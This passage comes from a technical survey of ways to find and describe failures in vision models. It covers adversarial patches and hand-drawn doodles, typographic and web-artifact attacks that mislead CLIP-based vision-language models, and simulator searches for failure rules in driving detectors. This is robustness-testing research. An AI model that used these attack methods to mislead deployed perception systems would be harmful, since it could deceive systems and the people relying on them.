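The last row is less impressive than it sounds, because each pair had 500 attempts (10 patches on each of 50 photographs). If each attempt independently had only a 1% chance of producing the target class, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. The third row is more informative because it shows that copy/paste attacks of this kind work mostly between classes the network already tends to confuse.

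As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same ratio. Of these patches, 10.4% reached a 50% success rate, compared with 6.9% for SNAFUE. SNAFUE's images therefore reached that rate about two-thirds as often as actual pieces of the target class, even though the target class was not among the network's top ten predictions for them.

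The control doesn't show that SNAFUE's patches work better than arbitrary ones. Showing that would require taking 300 random natural images for each pair, keeping the best ten and counting how many reached 50%. The control also doesn't rule out occlusion. Each patch covers 100 by 100 pixels of a 256-by-256 image, about 15% of the area, and could hide the detail that separates the source class from a similar one. The 10.4% isn't really an error rate either, because a network that answers "fly" when part of a fly is in the picture isn't clearly wrong.

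The figure also depends heavily on the set-up, because similar classes, larger patches and screening all make success easier. Pictures of the target class had almost no effect in the earlier experiment, where the classes were random and the patches were less than half as large relative to the photograph.

### How screening inflates the results

Keeping the best 10 of 300 patches makes them look better than they are. Suppose that every patch truly causes the predicted error on 10% of photographs. On 50 photographs, a patch will succeed 5 times on average, but some will be luckier than others. If the photographs are independent, the chance that a given patch succeeds at least 12 times is

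$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.0032$$

If 300 patches each have a true success rate of 10% and are tested on 50 photographs, we should expect about one to succeed at least 12 times by chance (300 × 0.0032 ≈ 0.97). The best patch will therefore typically show a success rate of about 24%, and the best ten will average about 20%. On new photographs, all of them would fall back to 10%.

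Luck alone can't explain the 3,451 patches that reached 50%, because a patch with a true success rate of 10% would almost never succeed on at least 25 of 50 photographs. But a patch with a true rate of 40% would do so about 10% of the time, so the 3,451 probably include some patches whose true rate is below 50%. If all 300 shortlisted images had a true rate of 40%, about 29 would reach 50%, more than enough to fill all ten places.

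This inflation affects the published figures only if the researchers scored the patches on the same photographs they used to choose them, which they appear to have done. They screened the patches on all 50 of the source class's photographs in ImageNet's validation set, then reported average success over 50 source photographs and mentioned no separate test set. If they pasted the patches again at new random positions for the final score, that would have removed only part of the inflation. The same doubt applies to their finding that screening more patches improved the success of those selected, since chance alone would produce a rise. Choosing the patches on 25 photographs and scoring them on the other 25 would have avoided the problem.

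### Attacks that people can redraw

Pasting in a natural object is one way to check that an attack doesn't depend on fine detail. Another is to have people copy the attack by hand. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, searched for one or three thin black curves that make a classifier err when drawn over a photograph. Their search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \log f_s\big(\psi(X, V; t_b)\big) + \alpha\,\frac{\|\phi(V)\|_1}{HW}$$

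Here $V$ holds the points that define the curves, $\psi$ draws them on the image $X$ after a small random shift or distortion $t_b$, and $f_s$ is the confidence in the true class. The distortions imitate the inaccuracy of a human hand. The last term is the share of the image that the doodle covers. It applies only once the doodle works, and the search then starts to shrink the doodle.

Nara and Matsui attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, by adding doodles to correctly classified photographs, 400 for each classifier. Twenty people then copied the doodles that caused misclassification, drawing freehand on computers and tablets.

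| Classifier | Curves | Successes drawn by computer (of 400) | Successes redrawn by hand | Share that survived redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

Most of the doodles that worked still worked when copied, so their effect can't depend on the exact pixels. Nara and Matsui don't compare their doodles with arbitrary scribbles, though, so the effect may not depend much on the particular shape either. Gilmer and colleagues found that random lines were enough to fool the digit classifier they tested.

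The researchers also turned some doodles into rules. One rule is that three small circles on a helicopter make ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane. They tested three of these rules by drawing new doodles on other photographs, and they show examples in which the rules held. This is the right kind of test, but the paper doesn't report how often the rules held. The rules may also be specific to one classifier, since doodles made for one of the two classifiers fooled the other less than 30% of the time.

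Nara and Matsui suggest why some doodles cause errors. When a doodle made the network mistake a crab for an ant, heat maps indicated that it had covered the part of the crab that the network previously relied on, leaving the network to rely on a leg that resembled an ant's. If this explanation is right, a plain black dot in the same place should work just as well. The heat maps aren't enough to confirm it, because a heat map can miss the true cause of an error. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches, covering about 8% of the image, that caused a misclassification without the heat map highlighting them. Those patches were designed to avoid being highlighted, so ordinary doodles may not have this effect.

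### The named feature or a hidden pattern

A feature-level adversary could look like coloured circles but work because of something else. Casper and colleagues ask whether their patches fool the network through their interpretable qualities or through "hidden motifs". For example, their crane patch makes the network classify images as pufferfish. At full size, both people and the network classify the patch as a crane, although its colouring and pattern are a little like a pufferfish's. When the patch shrinks to fit into a photograph, the crane's fine details may fade and leave the pufferfish-like pattern. If so, someone who named the motif "crane" would predict that other cranes would work, and would probably be wrong.

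The copy/paste test addresses this objection. A photograph of a traffic light contains no pattern that an optimiser put there, so if it causes the predicted error, natural features are enough to cause it. SNAFUE's results on clothing and traffic objects suggest that natural features are often not enough when the classes are dissimilar. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, while only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The synthetic patches may have contained patterns that no natural object has. It may also be that the right objects were missing from the pool or that SNAFUE failed to find them. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is correct.

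Even a successful paste doesn't show that the person named the right feature. SNAFUE selects natural images by their effect inside the network, and choosing from more than a quarter of a million images is a kind of optimisation too. The ten selected images may share a property that the person overlooks. In one attack between two dog breeds, redbone and vizsla, several of the images contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. When they asked language models to summarise each set of images, the summary for the killer-whale attack mentioned birds but not that they were black and white. A pasted robin should work only if the feature is birds, and a pasted chessboard only if it is black-and-white objects.

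A fair test would therefore settle the feature's name first. Someone who hasn't seen the network's responses would then collect, say, 30 photographs of coloured traffic lights, 30 of coloured balls and 30 of traffic lights in greyscale, and paste all 90 into new photographs of bees at the same size and position. If coloured circles cause the misclassification, the balls should produce it and the grey traffic lights should not. If only a few of the coloured traffic lights produce it, the name is too broad, and the original result depended on something particular to the photograph the researchers chose. None of the papers described so far reports such a test.

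It is also possible to derive the name from the network's internal activity, before anyone has seen a failure. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. Because it places images and texts in the same space, a direction in that space can be approximated by a short list of texts. Gandelsman and colleagues traced how each neuron affects the output through the later layers and found that the effect lies mostly along one direction:

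$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, M_{text}(t_j)$$

Here $r_n$ is the direction for neuron $n$, $M_{text}(t_j)$ is CLIP's representation of the text $t_j$, and only a few of the weights $\gamma_j$ are nonzero. The lists often contain unrelated concepts. For example, some neurons respond to both ships and cars.

The superposition accounts describe this kind of overlap, which implies that adding a concept that shares neurons with a wrong class should push CLIP towards that class. Gandelsman and colleagues generated images containing such concepts, and CLIP misclassified them at what they call a significant rate. They derived the prediction from the network's internals, so they could not have fitted the words to a failure they had already seen. But they generated new images instead of pasting an object into existing ones. A generated image may differ from an ordinary photograph in many ways, which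 makes it harder to attribute the error to the named concept.

### Tests on vision-language models

The classifiers that SNAFUE and the earlier methods attacked are now old. More recent work covers CLIP and its successors, as well as vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Several of these models, including LLaVA, use CLIP to process images. Researchers already knew that writing the name of a wrong class on a photograph can make such models choose that class, which they call a typographic attack. This is a copy/paste attack with a very simple rule, and it probably works because many web captions repeat the words visible in the picture.

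Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, looked for less obvious text and graphics with the same effect. They searched a collection of web images for text, logos and other graphics, and removed any text that exactly matched a class name. They then pasted each item at random positions into photographs of other classes and calculated the share of photographs that the model assigned to the target class. Finally, they chose the best position for each of the most effective items, usually at the top of the image.

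The winning items often seem to follow a rule. Brown logos and animal symbols led models to classify a person as having brown hair, red-and-white designs led to "Japan", and medical symbols led to "senior". Misspelt words such as "senors" also worked. Combining text with graphics raised the success rate to nearly 100% in some cases, and items found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. These figures are the best cases, and the selection effect applies here too.

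The design improves on SNAFUE's in two respects. Qraitem and colleagues chose their items on a small training subset, sometimes as small as ten photographs per class, which left other photographs for testing. They also point out that earlier studies of typographic attacks ignored occlusion, and they designed their measure of success to exclude errors caused by the pasted item hiding something important. But they describe what the winning graphics have in common only after seeing them. Pasting in new brown logos, with blue ones as a control, would test whether the colour causes the errors.

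*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an audit from April 2026, suggests that such weaknesses persist in newer models. It tested several versions of CLIP, as well as SigLIP2, PaliGemma2 and BLIP2, on typographic attacks and other misleading images. SigLIP2 performed best overall. Versions of CLIP built to be more robust sometimes did worse than ordinary ones on these images, so a defence against one kind of adversarial example can make a model more vulnerable to another. The audit measures how often the models fail on known attacks and doesn't derive new rules from the failures.

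Visible attacks on these models don't have to contain anything nameable. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared images that is optimized to push the model's internal representation of a person away from its usual region, not toward any particular wrong class. In the examples shown for CLIP, the model labels people as zebras, giraffes, elephants and, in one case, a frisbee. The paper suggests that the patch works on several related models partly because it doesn't need to imitate an object. There is therefore no reason to expect zebra stripes in the patch, even when the model labels a person as a zebra.

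## Searching scene conditions and extracting failure rules

Naming the feature behind an error is easier when researchers start from scene parameters, because they choose properties that already have names, such as the distance to the next car or the hour of the day. A simulator or image generator turns each combination of settings into a picture. Because the software placed every object itself, it can also check the model's answer without anyone labelling the image by hand. The procedure usually runs as follows:

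1. Choose the scene parameters and the range of each.
2. Draw settings from these ranges and render an image for each draw.
3. Run the model on the images.
4. Label each scene correct or incorrect.
5. Learn a rule that separates the incorrect scenes from the correct ones.
6. Generate new scenes that satisfy the rule and measure the error rate on them.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, express the aim as a formula. Let $g$ be the renderer, which turns parameters $f_1, \dots, f_n$ into an image, let $h$ be the model, and let $e$ be the check that marks its answer correct or incorrect. If each parameter has a range $D_i$, the task is to find smaller ranges $d_i \subseteq D_i$ that maximise

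$$P\big(e(h(g(f_1, \dots, f_n))) = \text{incorrect} \mid f_i \in d_i\big)$$

This probability is the precision of the failure rule. Narrowing a rule can raise its precision, so a useful method also has to favour rules that match many scenes.

### Error tables

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested squeezeDet, a fast object detector designed for driving, on images from a simple generator that places one, two or three cars on a road background. Fourteen numbers describe each image, covering the background, the cars and their positions, and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. On 750 random images from the generator, squeezeDet's precision (the share of its predicted boxes that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds) were both about 98%. The researchers counted an image as an error if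 either figure was below 75% for that image.

They built an error table with one row per image and one column per property. Ordered properties, such as brightness, need a different analysis from unordered ones, such as the type of car.

For unordered properties, Dreossi and colleagues looked for combinations that recur. In a table of 500 errors, 13 showed a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 of 500 is 2.6%, and the table contains no images that the model got right. If the same combination made up 2.6% of those images, it would be unrelated to the errors.

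For ordered properties, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out:

$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\| = 1}{\arg\max}\; \|E v\|$$

Each row of $E$ holds the ordered properties of one error, and each entry of $v_1$ shows how much one property contributes to the spread. The largest entries were 0.74 for the sideways position of the first car, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast. The paper interprets large entries in two opposite ways. It first says that a large entry means the model fails whatever that property's value, then treats these entries as evidence that the model is sensitive to position, brightness and contrast.

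The first interpretation makes more sense. If the model failed only on dark images, all the errors would have similar brightness, so brightness would contribute little to their spread even though it caused the failures. Comparing the errors with correctly handled images would avoid this confusion.

The researchers tested whether the table helps to predict errors. When they restricted the generator to the cars and backgrounds that recurred most, they found 329 errors in 10,000 attempts (3.3%), compared with 103 (1.0%) for uniform random sampling. However, they found 287 with a Halton sequence, which spreads its samples evenly over the space and uses no information about past errors. Random sampling should also cover the space fairly evenly over 10,000 images, so the two methods should have similar error rates. The gap between 103 and 287 suggests that they did not draw the same mix of scenes,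 which leaves the baseline error rate in doubt.

### SADA and the search for bad viewpoints

Instead of a table, a network can learn to propose settings that cause failures. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) placed 3D models of objects in a virtual street and varied eight parameters: the camera's distance, two camera angles, two angles for the light, and three values for the object's colour. They tested YOLOv3, a fast object detector, and counted a failure when its confidence in the true class was 0.3 or less.

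For each of 12 classes, they rendered 20,000 random settings and kept the 100 on which the detector's confidence was lowest. They then used these 100 settings to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces new settings and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the kept ones, with each trained against the other. They also ran a second round that added the first generator's settings to the pool. On average, the new settings fooled the detector 80.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for random settings. The rate for random settings is high, so YOLOv3 evidently performed poorly on these rendered objects from many angles.

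The 80.5% also comes from a small part of the space. With every parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1, the random settings had an average standard deviation of 0.584, compared with 0.100 for the proposed ones. If all eight parameters narrowed equally, the proposed settings would occupy less than a millionth of the original volume. The search found a region where the detector fails reliably, but that region may account for few of the detector's failures.

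Hamdi and colleagues describe what the proposed settings have in common. Views from above the front or rear of an object tended to fool the detector, as did light that reflected strongly off the surface. They also attacked a driving program in a simulator by changing the weather and the height and tilt of the camera. Slight changes to the camera affected the program most and changes to the weather affected it least, probably because it had trained in several kinds of weather but with only one camera position.

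Viewpoints and light directions learned on one 3D model were tested on another of the same class to see whether bad viewpoints carry over. Some of the 3D models had plain surfaces and others had detailed textures.

| Learned on | Tested on | Failure rate, learned settings | Failure rate, random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | Simple car | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Simple car | Detailed car | 0.0% | 26.0% |
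| Detailed car | Simple car | 90.4% | 70.4% |
| Simple motorbike | First detailed motorbike | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Simple motorbike | Second detailed motorbike | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| First detailed motorbike | Simple motorbike | 95.2% | 53.2% |

Someone who used the simple car to learn which viewpoints to avoid would have avoided the detailed car's safest ones. Settings learned on detailed models transferred better. In a second experiment, the researchers moved a pole across the view and searched for bad combinations of pole position and camera angle. Settings learned on the simple motorbike caused failures on the two detailed ones more than 90% of the time, compared with under 40% for random settings, probably because hiding part of an object has a similar effect however realistic the object is. But for cars, the learned settings caused failures only slightly more often than random ones, at 36.0%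 against 32.4%.

They also photographed a toy motorbike with a mobile phone under an office spotlight. The detector failed on 21% of photographs taken from the learned viewpoints and 4.3% of those from random ones. The comparison with random viewpoints makes this useful evidence, although the test covered only one toy.

### Describing scenes with a program

*Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that lets an engineer write down a condition and request more scenes that satisfy it, which is not easy with an error table or a learned generator. A Scenic program specifies which objects a scene contains, the distribution of each property, and the conditions the scene must meet. The software draws random scenes and discards those that break a condition. A plug-in then recreates each remaining scene in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which renders the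 image.

For example, one program used by Kim and colleagues describes a car standing on a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway. It fixes the camera at one spot on the game's map and sets the time between 6:00 and 18:00. It places the car at a random visible point on the island, turned up to 90 degrees either way. The car must be fully in view, in the right half of the picture, and between 5 and 20 metres away.

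Fremont and colleagues used the language to investigate a single failure, in which SqueezeDet detected three cars in an image of one car seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed but varied some properties, and generated 150 images from each program. Detection precision in the original scene was 33.3%, because only one of the three boxes was right. If precision rises when a property varies, that property probably contributed to the failure.

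| What varied | Detection precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original scene) | 33.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, angle and colour, slightly | 62.8% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Any position and angle | 67.5% |
| Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position within close range, same apparent angle | 52.4% |

They concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed. Each program changes one or a few properties and leaves the rest alone, which is a more careful way to identify a cause than counting the properties that recur among errors. But the properties interact. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3% on the original background, but only to 61.3% when the background varied too. The original background was probably easy, so testing on it alone would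 have overstated how much the car's model and colour mattered.

### Failure rules for four driving scenarios

Kim and colleagues carried out the fullest version of this procedure. They trained squeezeDet on 10,000 images from the same game, then wrote Scenic programs for four difficult situations. For each, they generated 950 scenes for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.

They labelled a scene correct if the detector's F1 score on it was above 0.8. This score combines detection precision and recall:

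$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of cars found, $FP$ the number of wrong or duplicate boxes, and $FN$ the number of cars missed. The threshold affects the scenarios differently. With one car, a single duplicate box lowers the score to 0.67, so the scene counts as a failure even though the detector found the car and the extra box may be harmless. With four cars, missing one gives a score of 0.86, so the scene counts as correct, which makes this scenario look easier than it is.

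The researchers tried two ways of learning rules. A decision tree splits the scenes again and again with yes-or-no questions, such as "is the car more than 11 metres away?", until most of the scenes in each group have the same label. Each path through the tree is a rule. An anchor starts instead from one scene $x$ and looks for a condition $A$ that is enough to keep the prediction the same almost everywhere it holds:

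$$P\big(\hat{c}(z) = \hat{c}(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big) \ge \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a high threshold, such as 95%. Finding an anchor requires checking many scenes $z$, and rendering them all would take too long. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model, $\hat{c}$, to predict from the scene parameters whether the detector would be correct, and searched for anchors using its predictions. An anchor thus explains the predictions of $\hat{c}$, and only the final test on new images shows whether it also applies to the detector.

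They also tried both methods with extra information from inside the detector. They looked for patterns of activity in one layer that went with correct or incorrect answers, and used them to divide each label into two groups. They hoped that scenes with the same pattern would share a cause and so be easier to describe. This grouping produced the most precise rule for success in each of the four scenarios. For failures it usually made the rules worse, probably because no single pattern covered more than 27.6% of the failures.

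Finally, they added each failure rule to its Scenic program and generated 500 new images. The table gives the best rule for each scenario.

| Scenario | Failure rule | Baseline error rate | Error rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car stands on a traffic island | Map x-coordinate at most −200.76; distance at most 8.84 m; the car is a Pranger | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another at a T-junction | After 7:30; any weather except "neutral"; first car less than 11.3 m away | 27.7% | 44.9% |
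| 3. Three cars merge, at a spot where the sun rises ahead | Before 8:00; "neutral" weather; first car's heading at most 218.08°; third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. One car cuts in while an oncoming car drifts over the centre line | Three cars are a Patriot, a Ninef and a Baller; narrow colour ranges for two of them | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In Scenario 1, the detector failed about two and a half times as often as usual when the other car was one particular model and close by. With 500 images, the 87.2% failure rate has a sampling error of about plus or minus three points, so chance does not explain the increase. Choosing the best of four rules for each scenario inflates the figures slightly, but not enough to explain increases of 45 points or more. The results depend on the method, and two of the 16 failure rules produced slightly lower error rates than the baseline.

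Kim and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that the detector fails on close cars. Fremont and colleagues had already found this weakness in another squeezeDet model in the same game, where the model drew extra boxes around a single car. The failures in Scenario 1 may also be extra boxes, but we can't tell from the labels. The difference matters because a vehicle might brake unnecessarily if its detector draws extra boxes, but might crash if the detector misses a car.

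The error rate was also lower on scenes that met the rules for success. In Scenario 1, it fell to 10.6% on the test scenes where the car's x-coordinate was at least −198.1. In the other three scenarios, it fell to 17.7%, 20.6% and 3.8% under the best success rules.

### How many of the failures the rules match

Kim and colleagues report that the recall of the failure rules on the test scenes was very low, and zero in some cases.

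It is possible to estimate why from the rules themselves. The game offered 14 car models, and by default the program chose among them evenly. At most about 1 in 14 scenes in Scenario 1 can therefore match a rule that requires a Pranger. Since the model errs on 87.2% of matching scenes and 34.7% of all scenes, the rule's recall is at most

$$\frac{\frac{1}{14} \times 0.872}{0.347} \approx 18\%$$

The distance condition reduces recall further. If distances were spread evenly between 5 and 20 metres, only about a quarter of the scenes with a Pranger would meet the condition, and recall would be below 5%.

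Scenario 4 is more extreme, because the chance of drawing the three named cars is 1 in 2,744, and the colour conditions reduce it to about 1 in 180,000. A set of 950 test scenes would almost certainly contain no match, so the recall would be zero. The set the researchers used to learn the rule is unlikely to contain more than one match, so the rule probably describes the surroundings of a single scene.

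Most of the failure rule's conditions may also be unnecessary. The success rule for the same scenario lists eight models for the nearest car, none of them the Patriot. This suggests that the nearest car's model matters but the third car's exact shade does not. Dropping one condition at a time and generating 500 more images would settle this with little computation, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

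The rule for Scenario 2 has the opposite problem of being too broad. About 81% of scenes satisfy its time and weather conditions, so we mainly learn from it that errors are more common when the first car is less than 11.3 metres away. Its error rate of 44.9% is much less striking than Scenario 4's, but its breadth means it probably matches a larger share of the failures.

The paper also gives a "feature space coverage" of 69% to 96% for these failure rules. This figure can't be the share of scenes that match the rules, so it doesn't show that the rules apply widely. If 69.2% of the scenes in Scenario 1 matched and the model failed on 87.2% of those, the overall error rate would be at least 60%, not 34.7%.

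### Conditions that stand in for something else

The success rule for Scenario 1 uses only a coordinate on the game's map. Kim and colleagues explain that, given the camera's position, an x-coordinate of at least −198.1 meant that the other car was more than 11 metres away. The coordinate was a proxy, a variable that predicts errors only because it is correlated with the real cause. A rule-learning method could select either the coordinate or the distance if both separate the scenes equally well. The coordinate rule would be meaningless on any other road, although "more than 11 metres away" might still hold.

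Other conditions in the table are probably proxies too. The rule for Scenario 3 gives the first car's heading as a compass-like angle on the map, but the image depends on the car's angle to the camera. The same rule requires a time before 8:00, and the researchers had positioned the camera so that the rising sun would cause glare. If glare is the cause, the dangerous hours on a west-facing road would be in the evening.

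Such proxies arise because each program fixed the camera's position and direction. Placing the camera on many different roads would break the link between coordinates and distance, so coordinates would no longer predict errors. An engineer can also replace map coordinates and absolute headings in the parameter list with distances and relative angles. Kim and colleagues added the distance and relative angle for Scenario 1 but kept the coordinates.

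A cause of errors can also be missing from the list of parameters. In Scenario 2, the game placed pedestrians near the camera although the program specified none, and the detector often reported them as cars. The game provided no data about these pedestrians and no way to remove them, so no rule could mention them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did poorly in that scenario. No method can fully predict errors from the parameters when one of the causes is unrecorded.

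### Retraining on scene failures

If a failure rule identifies a real weakness, training the model on scenes that match the rule should reduce that weakness. Dreossi and colleagues collected images that the original detector got wrong, added some of them to its 1,500 training images, and tested the retrained detector on 750 other images.

| Images added to the training set | Detection precision | Detection recall |
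|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 74.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing images | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 750 errors found by random sampling | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| 250 images chosen with the error table | 74.9% | 86.6% |

The error table gave nearly the same improvement with a third of the images. But part of every improvement is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the test images. They chose images on which the original detector failed, and some of those failures will have been due to chance in one training run, so a second detector trained on the unchanged data would probably do better on them too. The row for cropped and blurred copies is a partial control for this, and the other two methods clearly did better.

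They then repeated the cycle of finding errors and retraining. Accuracy on ordinary test images improved slightly. Finding enough new errors took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard this increase as an informal sign that the model is becoming more reliable. That sign applies only to images that their generator can produce from 35 backgrounds and 36 cars.

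How broadly a failure is described before retraining affects the detector's later performance. Fremont and colleagues replaced 10% of their detector's training images in three ways, all based on one image in which it had mistaken a single car for three. Altered copies of that image lowered detection precision on ordinary scenes from 82.9% to 78.7%. New scenes with a car close to the camera raised precision to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. New scenes that also restricted the viewing angle raised precision only to 84.0%. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted to the narrow range of angles.

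The result was similar for cars that partly hide one another. Replacing 5% of the training images with such scenes raised precision on images of this kind from 62.8% to 68.9%, without lowering accuracy on other images.

Fewer detection errors don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, studied this with automatic emergency brakes, which depend on a network to recognise obstacles. Many of the network's errors are harmless, for example when the obstacle is far away. To find the ones that matter, they analysed the braking system twice, first assuming that the network is always right and then that it is always wrong:

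$$U_{ROU} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

$U^{+}$ is the set of situations in which the vehicle stays safe with a perfect network, and $U^{-}$ is the set in which it stays safe even with a network that is always wrong. Safety depends on the network only in situations that are in $U^{+}$ but not in $U^{-}$, so the search for errors can concentrate on those.

In one experiment, the network had to recognise a cow on the road in a driving simulator. The researchers searched for orientations, positions and colours of the cow that led to a collision, and retrained the network on images it had misclassified. After retraining, the network reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but the car still hit the cow in the adversarial arrangement. The collision happened at a lower speed, apparently because the network recognised the cow earlier and the car braked sooner.

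### Newer simulators and reconstructed scenes

Later researchers have kept the basic procedure but changed where the scenes come from and what counts as a failure. *Scenic: A Language for Scenario Specification and Data Generation* (2020) describes a later version of the Scenic language, in which a program can specify how a scene changes over time as well as how its objects are arranged in space. Several studies from 2026 test whole driving systems in this way, and the failures they find are mostly collisions or missing reactions rather than wrong bounding boxes. These findings are less direct evidence about vision, because a vehicle can detect a pedestrian and still fail to brake.

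Collisions are so rare in most simulated drives that they alone provide little information to guide a search. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) therefore trains a hazard model to estimate a scene's risk from how close other road users come and how fast the gap is closing. The search then uses Stein variational gradient descent to move a group of candidate scenes towards higher risk while pushing them away from each other. This should make it less likely to converge on a single failure, as falsification methods tend to do. However, the hazard model adds a layer of approximation because it learns from a formula that the researchers wrote by hand.

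Scenes reconstructed from real drives resemble real roads more closely than video game scenes do. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as many soft coloured blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. A program then inserts a parked vehicle and makes a pedestrian step out from behind it. The scene's difficulty is measured by the time left before a collision when the pedestrian first comes into view. If the car travels at 10 metres per second and the chosen time is two seconds, the pedestrian appears when the front of the car is 20 metres away.

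The method sorts scenes into bins by this time and measures the failure rate in each. Those rates determine how many new training scenes each bin gets in the next round. Each bin is in effect a failure rule with one condition. The researchers chose that condition in advance, so it can't turn out to be an irrelevant one such as a map coordinate. The method also uses matching scenes with the same road and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The error tables lacked this kind of control, which is needed because a system that also brakes when no one is there hasn't necessarily detected the pedestrian.

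*Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, instead begins with known hazards on real roads, such as a speed-limit sign hidden by sun glare or misleading lane markings. Its benchmark, RoadTailBench, recreates the road layout and then adds bad light, weather or obstructions to measure where detection and decisions go wrong. Because the original hazards are real, a resulting failure rule is more likely to describe something drivers will meet, although the added weather and obstructions may not occur together in practice.

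Controlled scenes are also necessary because real recordings contain few of the relevant moments. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that nuScenes, a large collection of real driving data, has only a handful of frames in which a moving car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path. In real recordings, the hazard, the car's speed, the road layout and the driver's behaviour also change together, so their effects are hard to separate. The study therefore uses a simulator to add or remove the obstacle and change its distance while keeping everything else the same. These simulations test whether seeing the hazard changes what the system does. They are not meant to estimate how often real collisions would happen.

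## Describing failures in words with generative and language models

A simulator can vary only the properties that its programmers built into it. A driving game, for example, would not reveal that a network sometimes mistakes a crayfish in a net for a chain-link fence. Words are much less restrictive, and since 2022 researchers have used models that connect images with text to describe failures in ordinary phrases. They either collect images that a network misclassified and look for words that fit them, or start with a description, obtain matching images, and count the errors.

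### Naming groups of errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, tubes that doctors often insert to treat the condition. They therefore tended to make mistakes on patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital data may not record which X-rays show a drain, so an engineer may have to discover this group before measuring its error rate.

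Domino does this in three steps. It begins by converting each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the image's position in a space shared with text. For photographs it uses CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters, and adjusts the clusters to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

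Here $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true class and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer. If $\gamma$ were zero, the clusters would depend only on what the images look like. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters whose images share the same kind of error. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the class, and chooses the phrase $t$ that best matches what is left:

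$$\underset{t}{\arg\max}\; z_t \cdot \big(\bar{z}_{\text{cluster}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}\big)$$

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known answers from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, they created a weakness by making one kind of image rare, introducing a misleading correlation, or giving some images wrong labels. Domino found the affected group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first among thousands of phrases 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of weakness, and in the top ten about half the time.

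These scores are respectable for such a hard task, but a user who doesn't already know the weakness can't tell the correct names from the wrong ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security about failures they miss. They also found that, for photographs and trained classifiers, CLIP's embeddings located the groups no better than embeddings from a model trained on images alone, so the link to text seems to help mainly with naming.

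Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a single direction per class instead of clusters. They train a simple linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the network got right from those it got wrong. The direction $w$, perpendicular to the boundary, points from the hard images towards the easy ones. To name it, they take a general caption $r$, such as "a photo of a cat", and a more specific caption $c$, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", and score only what the extra words add:

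$$\text{score}(c) = w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\|c - r\|}$$

The caption with the lowest score describes the hardest images. For a network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the hard images included white cats on grass and black dogs.

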